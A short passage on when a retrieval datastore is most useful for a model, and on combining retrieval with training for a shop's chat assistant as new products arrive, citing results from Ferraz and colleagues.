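A datastore is most useful where success depends on local details, where similar situations recur, and where someone needs to see or delete the records behind a reply. It can also be combined with training. Results from Ferraz and colleagues suggest that a shop with enough chats should train its model with retrieved records in the prompt, then add new records as new products arrive.
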